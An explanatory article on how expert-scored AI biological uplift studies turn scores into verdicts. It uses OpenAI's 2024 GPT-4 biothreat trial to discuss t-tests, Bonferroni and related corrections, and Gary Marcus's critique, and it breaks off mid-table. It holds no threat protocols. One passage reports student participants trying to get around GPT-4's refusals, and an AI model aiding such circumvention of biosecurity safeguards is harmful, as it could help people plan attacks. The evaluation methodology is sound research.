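# Score aggregation and multiple-comparison corrections in expert-scored studies of AI biological uplift

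## What OpenAI's 2024 study measured, and how scores become a verdict

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves what people can do. This improvement is called uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way, as novices performing better than they would with the internet alone. Researchers give some participants the model in addition to the resources that everyone has, usually the internet, and compare the two groups' results. In biosecurity, the worry is that a chatbot might help somebody plan a biological attack. Researchers can't let participants carry out such a plan, so participants usually write plans or answer questions instead, and experts score what they wrote.

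AI developers run such studies before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial that compared a pre-launch version of Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a small group of novices. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection used it as one input to its assessment of Beam's biological risk.

The phrase "not statistically significant" had caused an argument in this field almost three years earlier, over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In that trial, 100 people worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, half of them with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and reported that the differences were not statistically significant.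 Footnote C added that "if we only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons", the difference "would be statistically significant". Both statements are based on the same participants, answers and scores, and differ only in the calculations done after scoring.

Other writers repeated the headline result without the footnote. The day after publication, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), on the news site Semafor, called the result good news, "sort of". More than two years later, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) said the trial found at most a mild, non-significant uplift. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, read the footnote and objected that OpenAI should not have applied the correction at all.

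OpenAI's 2024 findings about what GPT-4 could do are now of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High capability in biological and chemical risk, a category in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same biological and chemical rating for the two GPT-6.2 models of November 2026. Zhang and colleagues, working with models from 2025, found that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI than without it. The 2024 trial is still useful for its method, because OpenAI described the design and tests in enough detail to show how one set of scores can lead to two different verdicts.

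### The statistical terms

In a toy trial, seven people each write one plan. Four of them, chosen at random, get an AI model, and the other three get only the internet. These two groups are the trial's arms. An expert ranks the plans without ties, and the model arm's four plans take the top four places.

The model may have helped, or the draw may have put the four ablest planners together. There are 35 ways to pick four people out of seven. If the model had no effect, each would be equally likely, so the four best would end up in the model arm one time in 35, a probability of about 0.029. This is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. The calculation assumes that there is no effect, so 0.029 cannot also be the probability that the model is useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland,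 Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts that error first in its list of misinterpretations.

Alpha is the p-value below which researchers call a result statistically significant, commonly 0.05. The seven-person result is significant at that threshold. Greenland and colleagues insist on distinguishing alpha from the p-value, because researchers should fix alpha before the trial, as part of its design, and calculate the p-value from the data.

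The calculation above is a one-sided test because it counted only outcomes in which the model arm did better. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme outcomes in the opposite direction, here the case in which the model arm takes the four bottom places. This doubles the p-value to 2 in 35, about 0.057, so the result from the same seven plans is no longer significant. In large trials, using a one-sided test lowers the cut-off on the standard bell curve from 1.96 to 1.645, as *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* explains for a medical question where, as with uplift, researchers expect the effect to run one way. However, a one-sided test cannot detect harm, which in an uplift study would mean a model that makes people worse at the task.

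A false positive occurs when the model is useless but the four most able people are assigned to its arm by chance, and the researchers report an uplift that does not exist. A false negative can occur when the model does help, but one gifted participant with only the internet writes a plan that scores just above the weakest plan in the model arm. That one change in the ranking raises the one-sided p-value to 2 in 35, and the researchers wrongly report no significant uplift.

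With a fixed number of participants, a stricter alpha makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, as Gan (2025) illustrates with simulated data in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. Medical researchers conventionally plan for a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect and a 20% chance of a false negative when there is one. A 20% chance of a false negative means a power of 80%, where power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Gan interprets the difference between the two error rates as a sign that the convention puts more weight on avoiding false positives.

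Suppose the expert ranks the seven plans for originality as well as accuracy, and the researchers test both rankings. A useless model now has two chances to look useful. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing alpha by the number of tests in the family, which is the set of tests across which the researchers want to limit the chance of any false positive. With two tests, alpha falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The accuracy result, with a p-value of 0.029, is then no longer significant, even though the accuracy ranking hasn't changed.

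Footnote C depends on a change of this kind. To reach the other verdict, OpenAI would have had to both drop the correction and create a new score, the total across all tasks.

### Who took part, and with which model

OpenAI recruited two cohorts, 50 experts and 50 students, and analysed their results separately. The experts had PhDs in biology and professional experience handling biological material in a wet lab. The students had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to an internet-only arm and half to an arm with the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. People in the internet-only arm could use databases, articles, search engines and their own knowledge, but using generative AI meant disqualification.

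The student cohort was older and better trained than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or from comparing the students with the experts.

The cohorts are also hard to compare because they used different models. Students had the standard GPT-4, which refuses many dangerous requests, while experts had a research-only version that answers such requests directly. OpenAI restricted that version to vetted experts under supervision. Some students spent a lot of their time trying to get around the standard model's safeguards. OpenAI used a simple text search to flag refusals (and a few technical errors) and found them in 30 student conversations, about 10%, and 3 expert conversations, about 1%. A classifier built on GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with refusals or errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses.

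Expertise and model version are therefore confounded in this trial. If experts gain more than students, the reason could be that they know what to ask, since OpenAI did notice that their questions were more detailed, or that their model never refused. The design cannot separate these explanations. OpenAI's next trial of this kind could. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or an unrestricted, research-only version of GPT-4o. That trial kept the same five stages and reported pass rates.

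The 2024 trial also varied only access to GPT-4 and let participants decide how much to use it. A small fraction of the group with access never consulted it, while others relied on it entirely and visited no websites. OpenAI did not adjust for this, so its results measure the average effect of having access, whether or not participants used the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the results may understate how much the model can help a willing user, but defended the choice by arguing that real attackers might also underrate the tool.

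Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the experts worked at a secure site without their phones. The time limit seldom mattered, since only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median completion time was just over three hours in both cohorts. GPT-4 ran without web browsing or data-analysis tools, which probably made it less useful than it could have been. But OpenAI and its partner trained participants to get good answers from a language model. This training mattered more for the experts, few of whom used such models daily, than for the students, about half of whom did.

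### The tasks and the scoring

OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each stage. Each participant did all five tasks in random order, so that practice with the tools would not favour the later stages.

For safety, each of the five tasks concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could learn a complete route to a weapon by taking part. A participant's total score therefore measures how well they handle tasks of this sort in general, rather than how well they could carry out one plan. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the trial for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes it as resting on a single threat scenario, but that does not fit OpenAI's own account.

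OpenAI took five measurements of each answer:

- Accuracy, from 1 to 10: whether the answer contained all the key steps, with 10 for successful completion of the task.
- Completeness, from 1 to 10: whether it also contained the tacit details, the practical know-how that written protocols tend to omit.
- Innovation, from 1 to 10: whether the participant devised a new approach, including approaches that the rubric's writers had not foreseen.
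- Time taken, from the session records.
- Difficulty, from 1 to 10, as rated by the participant.

For the last two, help from the model would show up as a lower number.

Experts scored accuracy, completeness and innovation. Gryphon wrote a separate rubric for each task, with point-by-point criteria based on what an ideal answer would contain. Under the accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step received no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, since in practice the failure would have stopped the work there. Walsh points out that someone who slips early and gets everything else right therefore scores about the same as someone who gets nothing right.

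This rule applied only within a task, so a mistake in the acquisition task did not lower the score on the release task, which concerned a different agent. The scoring therefore treats steps as dependent on each other within a stage but not across stages. The rule probably also widened the spread of scores, because one omission could lower a score by several points, and a wider spread makes differences between arms harder to detect.

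One Gryphon expert, who had a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience assessing threats from dual-use science, scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them against an automatic grader. The human graders worked blind, without seeing whether an answer came from someone with a model or someone with a search engine. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but some may remain, because answers from the model arm tended to be longer and more detailed, and an attentive grader could have guessed which arm an answer came from. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the graders disagreed, and its description suggests that the second expert reviewed the first one's scores rather than scoring the answers independently.

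### The mean results

On accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Each gain is the difference between two arms' average scores, taken over the 25 people in each arm and the five stages. The scales run from 1 to 10, a range of nine points, so the accuracy gain was about 10% of the range for experts and a little under 3% for students.

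OpenAI found that accuracy improved in almost every stage for both cohorts, and that students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline in magnification and formulation.

Completeness is harder to interpret. Language models write long answers full of relevant detail, while people reading websites don't write down every detail they notice and think important. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore come from better note-taking. OpenAI raised this possibility and left it for further investigation.

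The other three metrics showed no clear uplift. Innovation scores were low in both arms, perhaps because participants relied on established techniques they knew would work. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without the model. Self-rated difficulty showed no clear trend. Participants' search histories showed that they found relevant material online more easily than OpenAI had anticipated, which may have left less room for the model to help.

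### From means to "not statistically significant"

A difference of 0.88 points means little until one knows how much scores vary between people who have the same resources. If experts in the same arm typically differ from one another by four points, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.88 between two groups of 25. If they differ by half a point, it hardly ever would. The t-test, which William Gosset of the Guinness brewery published in 1908 under the name "Student", makes this comparison. As *Operating with Data*, a statistics primer for surgeons, describes it, the test sets the difference between the group means against the variation within the groups. For two arms of equal size it computes

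$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{internet}}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the two means, *s* is the standard deviation of scores within an arm (a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average) and *n* is the number of people per arm. A larger *t* gives a smaller p-value.

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort" to check whether the model arm did better than the internet-only arm. It compared the p-values with a Bonferroni-corrected alpha and found no significant differences.

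To check its result, OpenAI repeated the procedure with the Mann-Whitney U test, which replaces scores with ranks, much as the expert did in the seven-person trial. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends this test for skewed data and for ordinal scales, on which a higher score is better but the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. Rubric scores fit that description well. The result was still non-significant, so it does not depend on treating the rubric's points as equal units. The rank tests don't show whether it depends on the multiple-comparison correction, because OpenAI applied the same correction in both analyses.

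OpenAI does not state how many tests it ran. The total would be 50 if it tested every combination of five metrics, five stages and two cohorts and counted them all as one family. Without the number of tests, a reader cannot calculate the corrected alpha. The text also does not give the p-values for the comparisons of means, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts' gain in formulation, for example, missed the corrected alpha narrowly or by a wide margin.

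The headline gains of 0.88 and 0.25 are averages over five stages, whereas OpenAI describes testing each stage separately. Each average is the total-accuracy result divided by five, so the 0.88 corresponds to a lead of 4.4 points out of a possible 50 for the experts with GPT-4. A t-test gives the same p-value for a total as for its average, because dividing every score by five shrinks the difference and the spread equally. The footnote OpenAI attached to its statement that the gains were not statistically significant, footnote C, therefore gives the result of testing the headline quantity directly.

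Footnote C refers to "this difference" in the singular, but the sentence in the main text gives two, one for experts and one for students. The formula above helps narrow down which is meant. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at an alpha of 0.05 requires *t* to reach about 1.68. The experts' gain of 0.88 reaches this threshold if the standard deviation of their average scores is below roughly 1.9 points, which is quite possible on this scale. The students' gain of 0.25 reaches it only if the standard deviation is below about 0.53. Nearly all the students would then be within about one point of their arm's average, which would be surprising under a rubric that can deduct several points for one early mistake. Pooling both cohorts gives a gain of about 0.57 with 50 people per arm, which requires a standard deviation below about 1.7. Footnote C therefore almost certainly refers to either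 the experts or all 100 participants together, but its wording does not settle which.

OpenAI did not rest its case on these tests alone. It also counted how many participants reached a score of 8 out of 10, and it cautioned that conventional statistics guard against false positives in a setting where false negatives may cost more. But the phrase that later summaries repeated came from the comparison of means, and anyone who wants to reproduce or dispute it has to make the following choices between the graders' score sheets and the word "significant":

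- Which scores to combine: each stage by itself or a total over all five, and accuracy alone or accuracy alongside the other metrics.
- Over which people: experts, students, or both cohorts pooled.
- With what summary: the mean, the ranks, or the number of answers above some score.
- Against what alpha: 0.05, or 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and in that case which tests belong to the family.

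## Whether to correct for multiple comparisons

If a model has no effect, a test at an alpha of 0.05 still produces a false positive one time in 20, so someone who runs dozens of such tests should expect a few. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. A podcast from the FDA, the US drug regulator, illustrates this with rain. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one day is close to 20%.

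The calculation for tests has the same form. Each test of a useless model avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, where α is alpha. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all *m* of them avoid a false positive is (1 − α) to the power *m*. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is what remains:

$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

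If a model provides no uplift and each test uses an alpha of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent tests, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. Fifty such tests would produce 2.5 false positives on average.

The tests in OpenAI's 2024 trial were not independent. Each participant contributed to 25 comparisons (five metrics in each of five stages), and people who write accurate answers probably write complete ones too. Positively correlated tests tend to produce false positives together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. If 50 tests always agreed, the family-wise error rate would be 5%, the same as for a single test. The rate for 50 uncorrected tests in OpenAI's design was therefore probably between 5% and 92%, and a narrower estimate would require knowing how strongly the scores were correlated.

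The Bonferroni correction works however the tests are related. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If each of *m* tests has an alpha of α/*m*, then

$$\text{FWER} \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

When tests are related, the actual error rate falls below α, so the correction is stricter than necessary and makes real effects harder to detect.

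Some researchers multiply each p-value by the number of tests instead of dividing alpha by it, which gives the same significance results. The product is not a probability and can exceed 1. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) deliberately leaves the products uncapped in a table of ten patient characteristics from a cancer drug trial, where a p-value of 0.35 becomes 3.50.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

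Bonferroni is the simplest and least powerful of the three common corrections. Suppose a researcher tests accuracy in each of five stages and gets the hypothetical p-values below. Without a correction, four of the five would be significant at 0.05.

| P-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
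| 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with α/5, as Bonferroni does. If that test passes, the researcher compares the next smallest p-value with α/4, then the next with α/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.011 pass but 0.026 fails, so 0.026 and all larger p-values are non-significant.

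Holm's method limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni does, despite its looser cut-offs. Suppose the model truly has no effect in *k* of the five stages. A false positive requires one of those *k* tests to pass. When the researcher reaches the first of them, at most 5 − *k* other tests have come before it, so its cut-off is at most α/*k*. Each of the *k* tests has at most an α/*k* chance of passing that cut-off, and these chances add up to at most α, as before. Holm's method also never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni.

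In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Their procedure starts with the largest p-value and works down, comparing the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with α × *i*/*m*. Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, that result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. In the table, 0.300 and 0.045 fail and 0.026 passes, so three results are significant. If the model has no effect anywhere, every discovery is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, the two rates differ, and the procedure has more power than corrections that limit the family-wise error rate.

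Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that included 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. Nine p-values were below 0.05, but only three were below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. The reduction in deaths had the fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095. It was not significant under Bonferroni, but it was under the new procedure, which gave it a cut-off of 0.013.

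They also gave a reason to prefer the looser standard in studies with several endpoints. The overall conclusion that a treatment is better can be right even if one of the results supporting it is a false positive. The same holds for uplift. If GPT-4 really improved accuracy in four stages and the apparent gain in the fifth was a fluke, GPT-4 would still have helped.

Switching to Holm's method could not have changed OpenAI's verdict. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so when no test passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure might have changed the verdict. If ten of 50 p-values had been at or below 0.01, all ten would have been significant under that procedure, even if none had met Bonferroni's threshold of 0.001. However, Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof assumes independent tests, and OpenAI's were not independent.

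### Counting the family

The number of tests matters more than the choice among these methods. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it ran or its starting alpha, so the numbers below are inferred from its description and assume a starting alpha of 0.05. The last column gives the smallest observed standardised effect (d) that would be significant in a one-sided t-test with 25 people per arm. Here d is the difference between the arms' mean scores divided by the score's standard deviation.

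| Family | Tests | Corrected alpha | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics, stages and cohorts | 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy in each stage and cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| Total accuracy in each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| One total accuracy score | 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The count of 50 best fits OpenAI's statement that it ran tests for every metric, task and cohort. The count of 10 would apply if it had treated accuracy as a family of its own, which nothing in its description suggests. The last two rows are possible readings of footnote C, where OpenAI called total accuracy significant on the grounds that assessing it alone would remove the need to adjust. That implies a single test. But OpenAI analysed experts and students separately everywhere else, and two cohorts have two totals. The footnote's reasoning therefore works only if OpenAI pooled the cohorts or regarded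 each of them as a separate question. (Pooling would also double the number of people per arm, and a d of 0.33 would then be enough.)

OpenAI's starting alpha is also uncertain. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the usual values as 0.05 for two-sided tests and 0.025 for one-sided tests, so that the chance of wrongly finding a benefit is 2.5% either way. OpenAI's tests were one-sided. If it started from 0.05, it allowed twice the false-positive rate customary in drug trials, and the "significant" total in footnote C might not have passed the FDA's usual standard.

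Critics regard this dependence on the number of comparisons as the correction's main defect. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that the number of other comparisons researchers make should not change how they interpret a result. A doctor who finds a low blood count would not call it normal because she had also ordered a platelet count. Perneger also asked whether the correction should count unpublished tests, tests in later papers from the same data, or every test in an investigator's lifetime.

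OpenAI's trial raises both difficulties. If the company had measured only accuracy, and not completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty, the alpha for the same accuracy scores would have been 0.005 instead of 0.001. The company also repeated its analysis with rank tests and ran further tests on the number of high scores. Including all of these brings the family to well above 50 tests.

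Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replied that correcting for every test in a researcher's career is one extreme and treating each test in isolation is another. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, like the choice of sample size or alpha, but some choices are easier to defend than others. He doubted that any competent statistician would use a stricter threshold for the test of main interest because the researchers had also run some descriptive follow-up tests. By that reasoning, 0.001 is hard to defend as the threshold for accuracy. Meeting it on any one of 50 tests would show only that GPT-4 improved at least one outcome, perhaps how difficult the tasks felt, and few readers were worried about that.

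### Marcus's argument

Marcus published his objection in February 2024. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. OpenAI had one hypothesis before it collected any data, namely that using a language model makes people more accurate.
2. The Bonferroni correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist tries many uncorrelated tests without a clear prior hypothesis and reports whichever one looks interesting.
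3. A single t-test on all the accuracy scores combined needs no correction, and by OpenAI's own footnote it is significant.
4. The correction was therefore inappropriate and led OpenAI to underreport a real result.

Marcus thought the mistake was probably unintentional. He called it the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one makes a weak result look significant. He also faulted OpenAI for reporting neither the p-value nor the test it had used. The appendix does name the tests, but the complaint about the missing p-value is fair.

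**Whether there was one prior hypothesis.** OpenAI clearly expected any effect of GPT-4 to be positive, and its one-sided tests make sense only under that expectation. But it named no primary endpoint, meaning a measure chosen in advance for comparing the arms and deciding the result. It asked a separate question for each of its five metrics, including whether GPT-4 led to more novel protocols and whether it saved time, and a positive answer to any of them would have supported the hypothesis that GPT-4 helps.

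Marcus has good grounds for putting accuracy first. OpenAI lists it first, states its headline conclusion in terms of it, and defines it as the metric on which a 10 means the participant completed the task. But choosing accuracy doesn't determine how to combine five stages and two cohorts. Marcus's essay gives two candidates for the right test. One is a simple t-test on the combined scores, which he calls the most obvious choice. The other, which he credits to a colleague and calls more sophisticated, is an analysis of covariance (a comparison of group means that adjusts for other variables) on a *weighted* sum. Both are reasonable, but somebody would have had to choose the test, the weights, and the variables to adjust for before seeing the scores.

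Marcus would reserve the Bonferroni correction for large numbers of tests without preplanned hypotheses. Marcus cites a review that advises against using the correction "routinely", wording that matches Armstrong's *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (2014). That paper says researchers should also consider the correction in two other cases: when they need a single test of whether there is any effect at all, and when it is imperative to avoid a false positive.

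Exempting planned tests from correction also has a mathematical problem. The formula for the family-wise error rate includes the number of tests and their alpha, but not whether the tests were planned. If a model provides no uplift, running 50 tests carries the same risk of a false positive whether or not they were specified in advance. Frane found the exemption in several statistics textbooks and could see no scientific basis for it. He pointed out that corrections work worst when researchers have no plan, because they could have run any number of other tests, so nobody knows how many to correct for. The FDA tells drug companies to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance and then choose a correction that fits them.

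Marcus's requirement that the tests be uncorrelated is closer to correct. Bonferroni is still valid when tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary, and OpenAI's tests within each cohort were surely correlated.

OpenAI disclosed in footnote C that its result for total accuracy would have been statistically significant without the correction, though few later writers repeated this. A single p-value below 0.05 cannot establish that the effect is real. Walsh wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", but the footnote covers only total accuracy. OpenAI does not say in its text how many of the separate stage comparisons would have passed at 0.05.

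The strongest reason for some correction is that OpenAI singled out total accuracy after the scores were in. It could have written the same kind of footnote about total completeness, or about either cohort alone. If the model doesn't help, the chance that at least one of the two cohorts passes at 0.05 on total accuracy is almost 10%. Including completeness makes four totals and raises the chance to as much as 18.5%, though it would be lower in practice because accuracy and completeness are related. OpenAI comments only on accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether any other total passed.

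This selection effect is modest. Many statisticians would have chosen total accuracy as a summary without seeing any data, and allowing for two or four totals requires a much smaller correction than allowing for 50 tests. Still, the result in footnote C is weaker evidence than the same p-value would have been from a test named in advance. Marcus seems to accept the remedy, because he ends by asking for a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test", meaning one that the researchers record publicly before they begin. He is less careful when he highlights the experts' apparent gain in formulation, which is one of ten such comparisons, each covering one stage in one cohort.

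### Matching the correction to the claim

Some epidemiologists would have rejected the correction whether or not OpenAI had named an endpoint. Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that routine corrections assume chance is the first explanation for whatever one observes, and that no empirical scientist should assume this. He reasoned that nature follows regular laws, so many associations in real data are genuine, and a correction makes researchers miss more of them. He would rather follow up a lead that turns out to be wrong than miss an important finding. Perneger added that a researcher who rejects the "universal null hypothesis", that there is no effect on any variable, still doesn't know which variables differ or how many.

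Frane answered that small samples can produce false associations even when real ones exist. The risk also doesn't require every effect to be absent, since two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the family-wise error rate. He also accused Perneger of an error, because a Bonferroni correction does permit conclusions about individual variables. It limits the chance of any false positive, whichever effects are real. Frane is right about this. If one of OpenAI's stages had passed at 0.001, the company could have named that stage.

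Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, takes a position between these camps. He supports correcting when one significant result among several would be enough to establish the claim. For example, a researcher who would claim a gender difference in attitudes to science after finding one in any of biology, chemistry or physics has three chances to be wrong and should correct for three tests. A researcher who makes a separate claim about each subject doesn't need to correct, because the chance of error in each claim remains 5%, even though the chance of at least one error across the three is higher.

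Rubin objects to correcting for a whole family of tests and then drawing conclusions about each test separately. In one of his examples, researchers compared two ways of studying and tested both how much students expected to learn and how much they did learn. They divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by two, which made the difference in actual learning, with a p-value of 0.048, non-significant. Yet they never made a joint claim that would have required the correction. Rubin cites a review of 109 psychology and methods articles that had used corrections, all of which interpreted every test with a reported p-value separately. He blames the habit partly on ritual, and in another of his examples the researchers had added the correction because a peer reviewer asked for it. A statistician friend of Marcus's similarly suspected that somebody at OpenAI "doing stats robotically" might have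 analysed the data this way.

By Rubin's standard, OpenAI's correction was inconsistent. The company called specific gains in accuracy "not statistically significant", using an alpha that appears to have been set for a family of tests that included innovation, time and difficulty. Its tests instead supported a joint statement that no comparison gave strong enough evidence to conclude that GPT-4 improves at least one of the outcomes it measured.

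Goeman rejected this reasoning in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (2022), his review of an earlier paper by Rubin. He argued that the family-wise error rate is the chance that a *study* leads to at least one false claim, and that readers have good reason to care about that. His example is an xkcd comic in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and newspapers report the one colour with a significant result. If no colour causes acne, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If two colours do cause it, the chance is still 60%.

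He also found a contradiction in Rubin's rule. The rule lets a researcher claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but requires a correction for the claim that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first. A more precise claim ought to need at least as much evidence as a vaguer one.

Rubin and Goeman disagree less about practice than about principle. Goeman allows that uncorrected tests might be defensible if researchers presented every result side by side with equal emphasis. He objects to picking out the significant one. Rubin's 5% is the right figure for someone who would have looked at the formulation result whatever it was, but not for someone who hears about formulation because it had the largest gain. OpenAI charted its stages side by side, so there is a case for judging each at the 0.05 level, but that case no longer holds once a writer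 picks the most alarming stage for a headline.

Applied to the experts' accuracy scores in the five stages, these distinctions give different standards for claims that sound much alike:

| Claim about experts' accuracy | Evidence required | Alpha for each test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 raises it in at least one stage | Any one of five tests passes | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 raises it in every stage | All five tests pass | 0.05 |
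| GPT-4 raises it in formulation, a stage named in advance | The formulation test passes | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 raises it in whichever stage shows the largest gain | The best of five tests passes | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 raises the total over all stages, a score named in advance | The test of the total passes | 0.05 |

"Some stage is uplifted" needs the correction because a useless model would have up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests at 0.05. "Accuracy is uplifted", meaning total accuracy, gives the same useless model one chance in 20. A significant total would support the weaker claim too, since a total cannot rise unless at least one stage does, although it would not identify the stage. (A total can reach significance even when no single stage does, for reasons that have to do with how scores combine.)

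The claim that GPT-4 helps in every stage needs no correction, because it requires all five tests to succeed. Frane notes that when a drug must succeed on all outcomes at once, extra tests give a useless treatment no extra chances. Researchers should not relax alpha either, even though five independent flukes in a row are very unlikely. GPT-4 might help greatly in four stages and not at all in the fifth, in which case only the alpha of the fifth test would protect against making the false claim.

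Correcting across many tests does suit OpenAI's trial for one purpose, which is limiting false alarms. Perneger, who generally opposed Bonferroni corrections, accepted them for repeated decisions like those in quality control. A factory that takes 20 samples from a batch of light bulbs and rejects the batch if any one sample looks bad will reject too many good batches unless it tightens the standard for each sample. OpenAI similarly described its evaluation as a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution about a given model. If the company meant to act whenever any metric in any stage showed uplift, 50 uncorrected tests could have raised a false alarm for most harmless models. It would have had to state that rule beforehand and decide what rate of false alarms it could tolerate, which need not be 5%.

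OpenAI announced no such rule, and the claim it published and Marcus disputed was about accuracy. For that claim, the defensible alpha is 0.05 if there was one pooled total and 0.025 if there was a total for each cohort. The FDA's convention for one-sided tests would halve these to 0.025 and 0.0125. If footnote C concerns only the experts, the unreported p-value would meet all of these thresholds if it was 0.01, but only the 0.05 threshold if it was 0.04.

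## One total score or a separate test for each stage

A participant's score on one task depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as whether the task happened to suit them or whether an early mistake lost them credit for later steps. Some of this luck evens out over five tasks, so average scores vary less between participants than scores on a single task do. This makes an uplift of a given size easier to distinguish from chance.

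### Why averaging sharpens a test

Suppose that scores have the same standard deviation, *s*, in all five stages, and that any two stages have the same correlation, *r*. The correlation is 0 if doing well in one stage tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if the two scores always rise and fall together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is *s*² for each stage. The variance of a participant's total is the sum of the five variances plus *rs*² for each of the 20 ordered pairs of different stages. Dividing by 25 converts this into the variance of the participant's mean:

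$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{5s^2 + 20rs^2}{25} = \frac{s^2(1+4r)}{5}$$

Averaging the scores from five stages cuts the variance to a fifth of its single-stage value if the stages are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if they are perfectly correlated, because the other four tasks then add no new information about the participants.

This example uses 25 experts per arm and a gain of 0.88 points, as in OpenAI's trial. The other inputs are invented: a standard deviation of 2 for each stage, a correlation of 0.3 between stages, and the same gain in every stage. A t-test on one stage gives a *t* of about 1.56 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. The mean of the five stages has a standard deviation of only 1.33, so *t* rises to about 2.35 and the p-value falls to about 0.01. The mean, or equivalently the total, is significant at 0.05 and also at 0.025, the corrected alpha for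 two totals. It is not significant at 0.005 or 0.001, the corrected alphas for families of 10 and 50 tests.

OpenAI's statements in the main text and the footnote both hold in this example. But the example complicates Marcus's diagnosis that the Bonferroni correction had hidden a real result. The result becomes significant only if the scores are added up and the correction is also removed. Removing the correction from the stage-by-stage tests would change nothing, because each of them misses even the uncorrected threshold of 0.05, and the total score would still miss the corrected threshold of 0.001.

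A single stage would need about 57 experts per arm to reach the same *t* of 2.35. Adding tasks is an easy substitute for adding people, which matters in this field because OpenAI kept its sample small partly to limit how many people learned about biological threats. Each added task helps less, though. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of participants' mean scores can't fall below about 1.1 however many tasks are added, because some participants are better than others at all such tasks.

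The result is sensitive to the correlation, as the same example shows with other values of *r*:

| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of the mean | *t* | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
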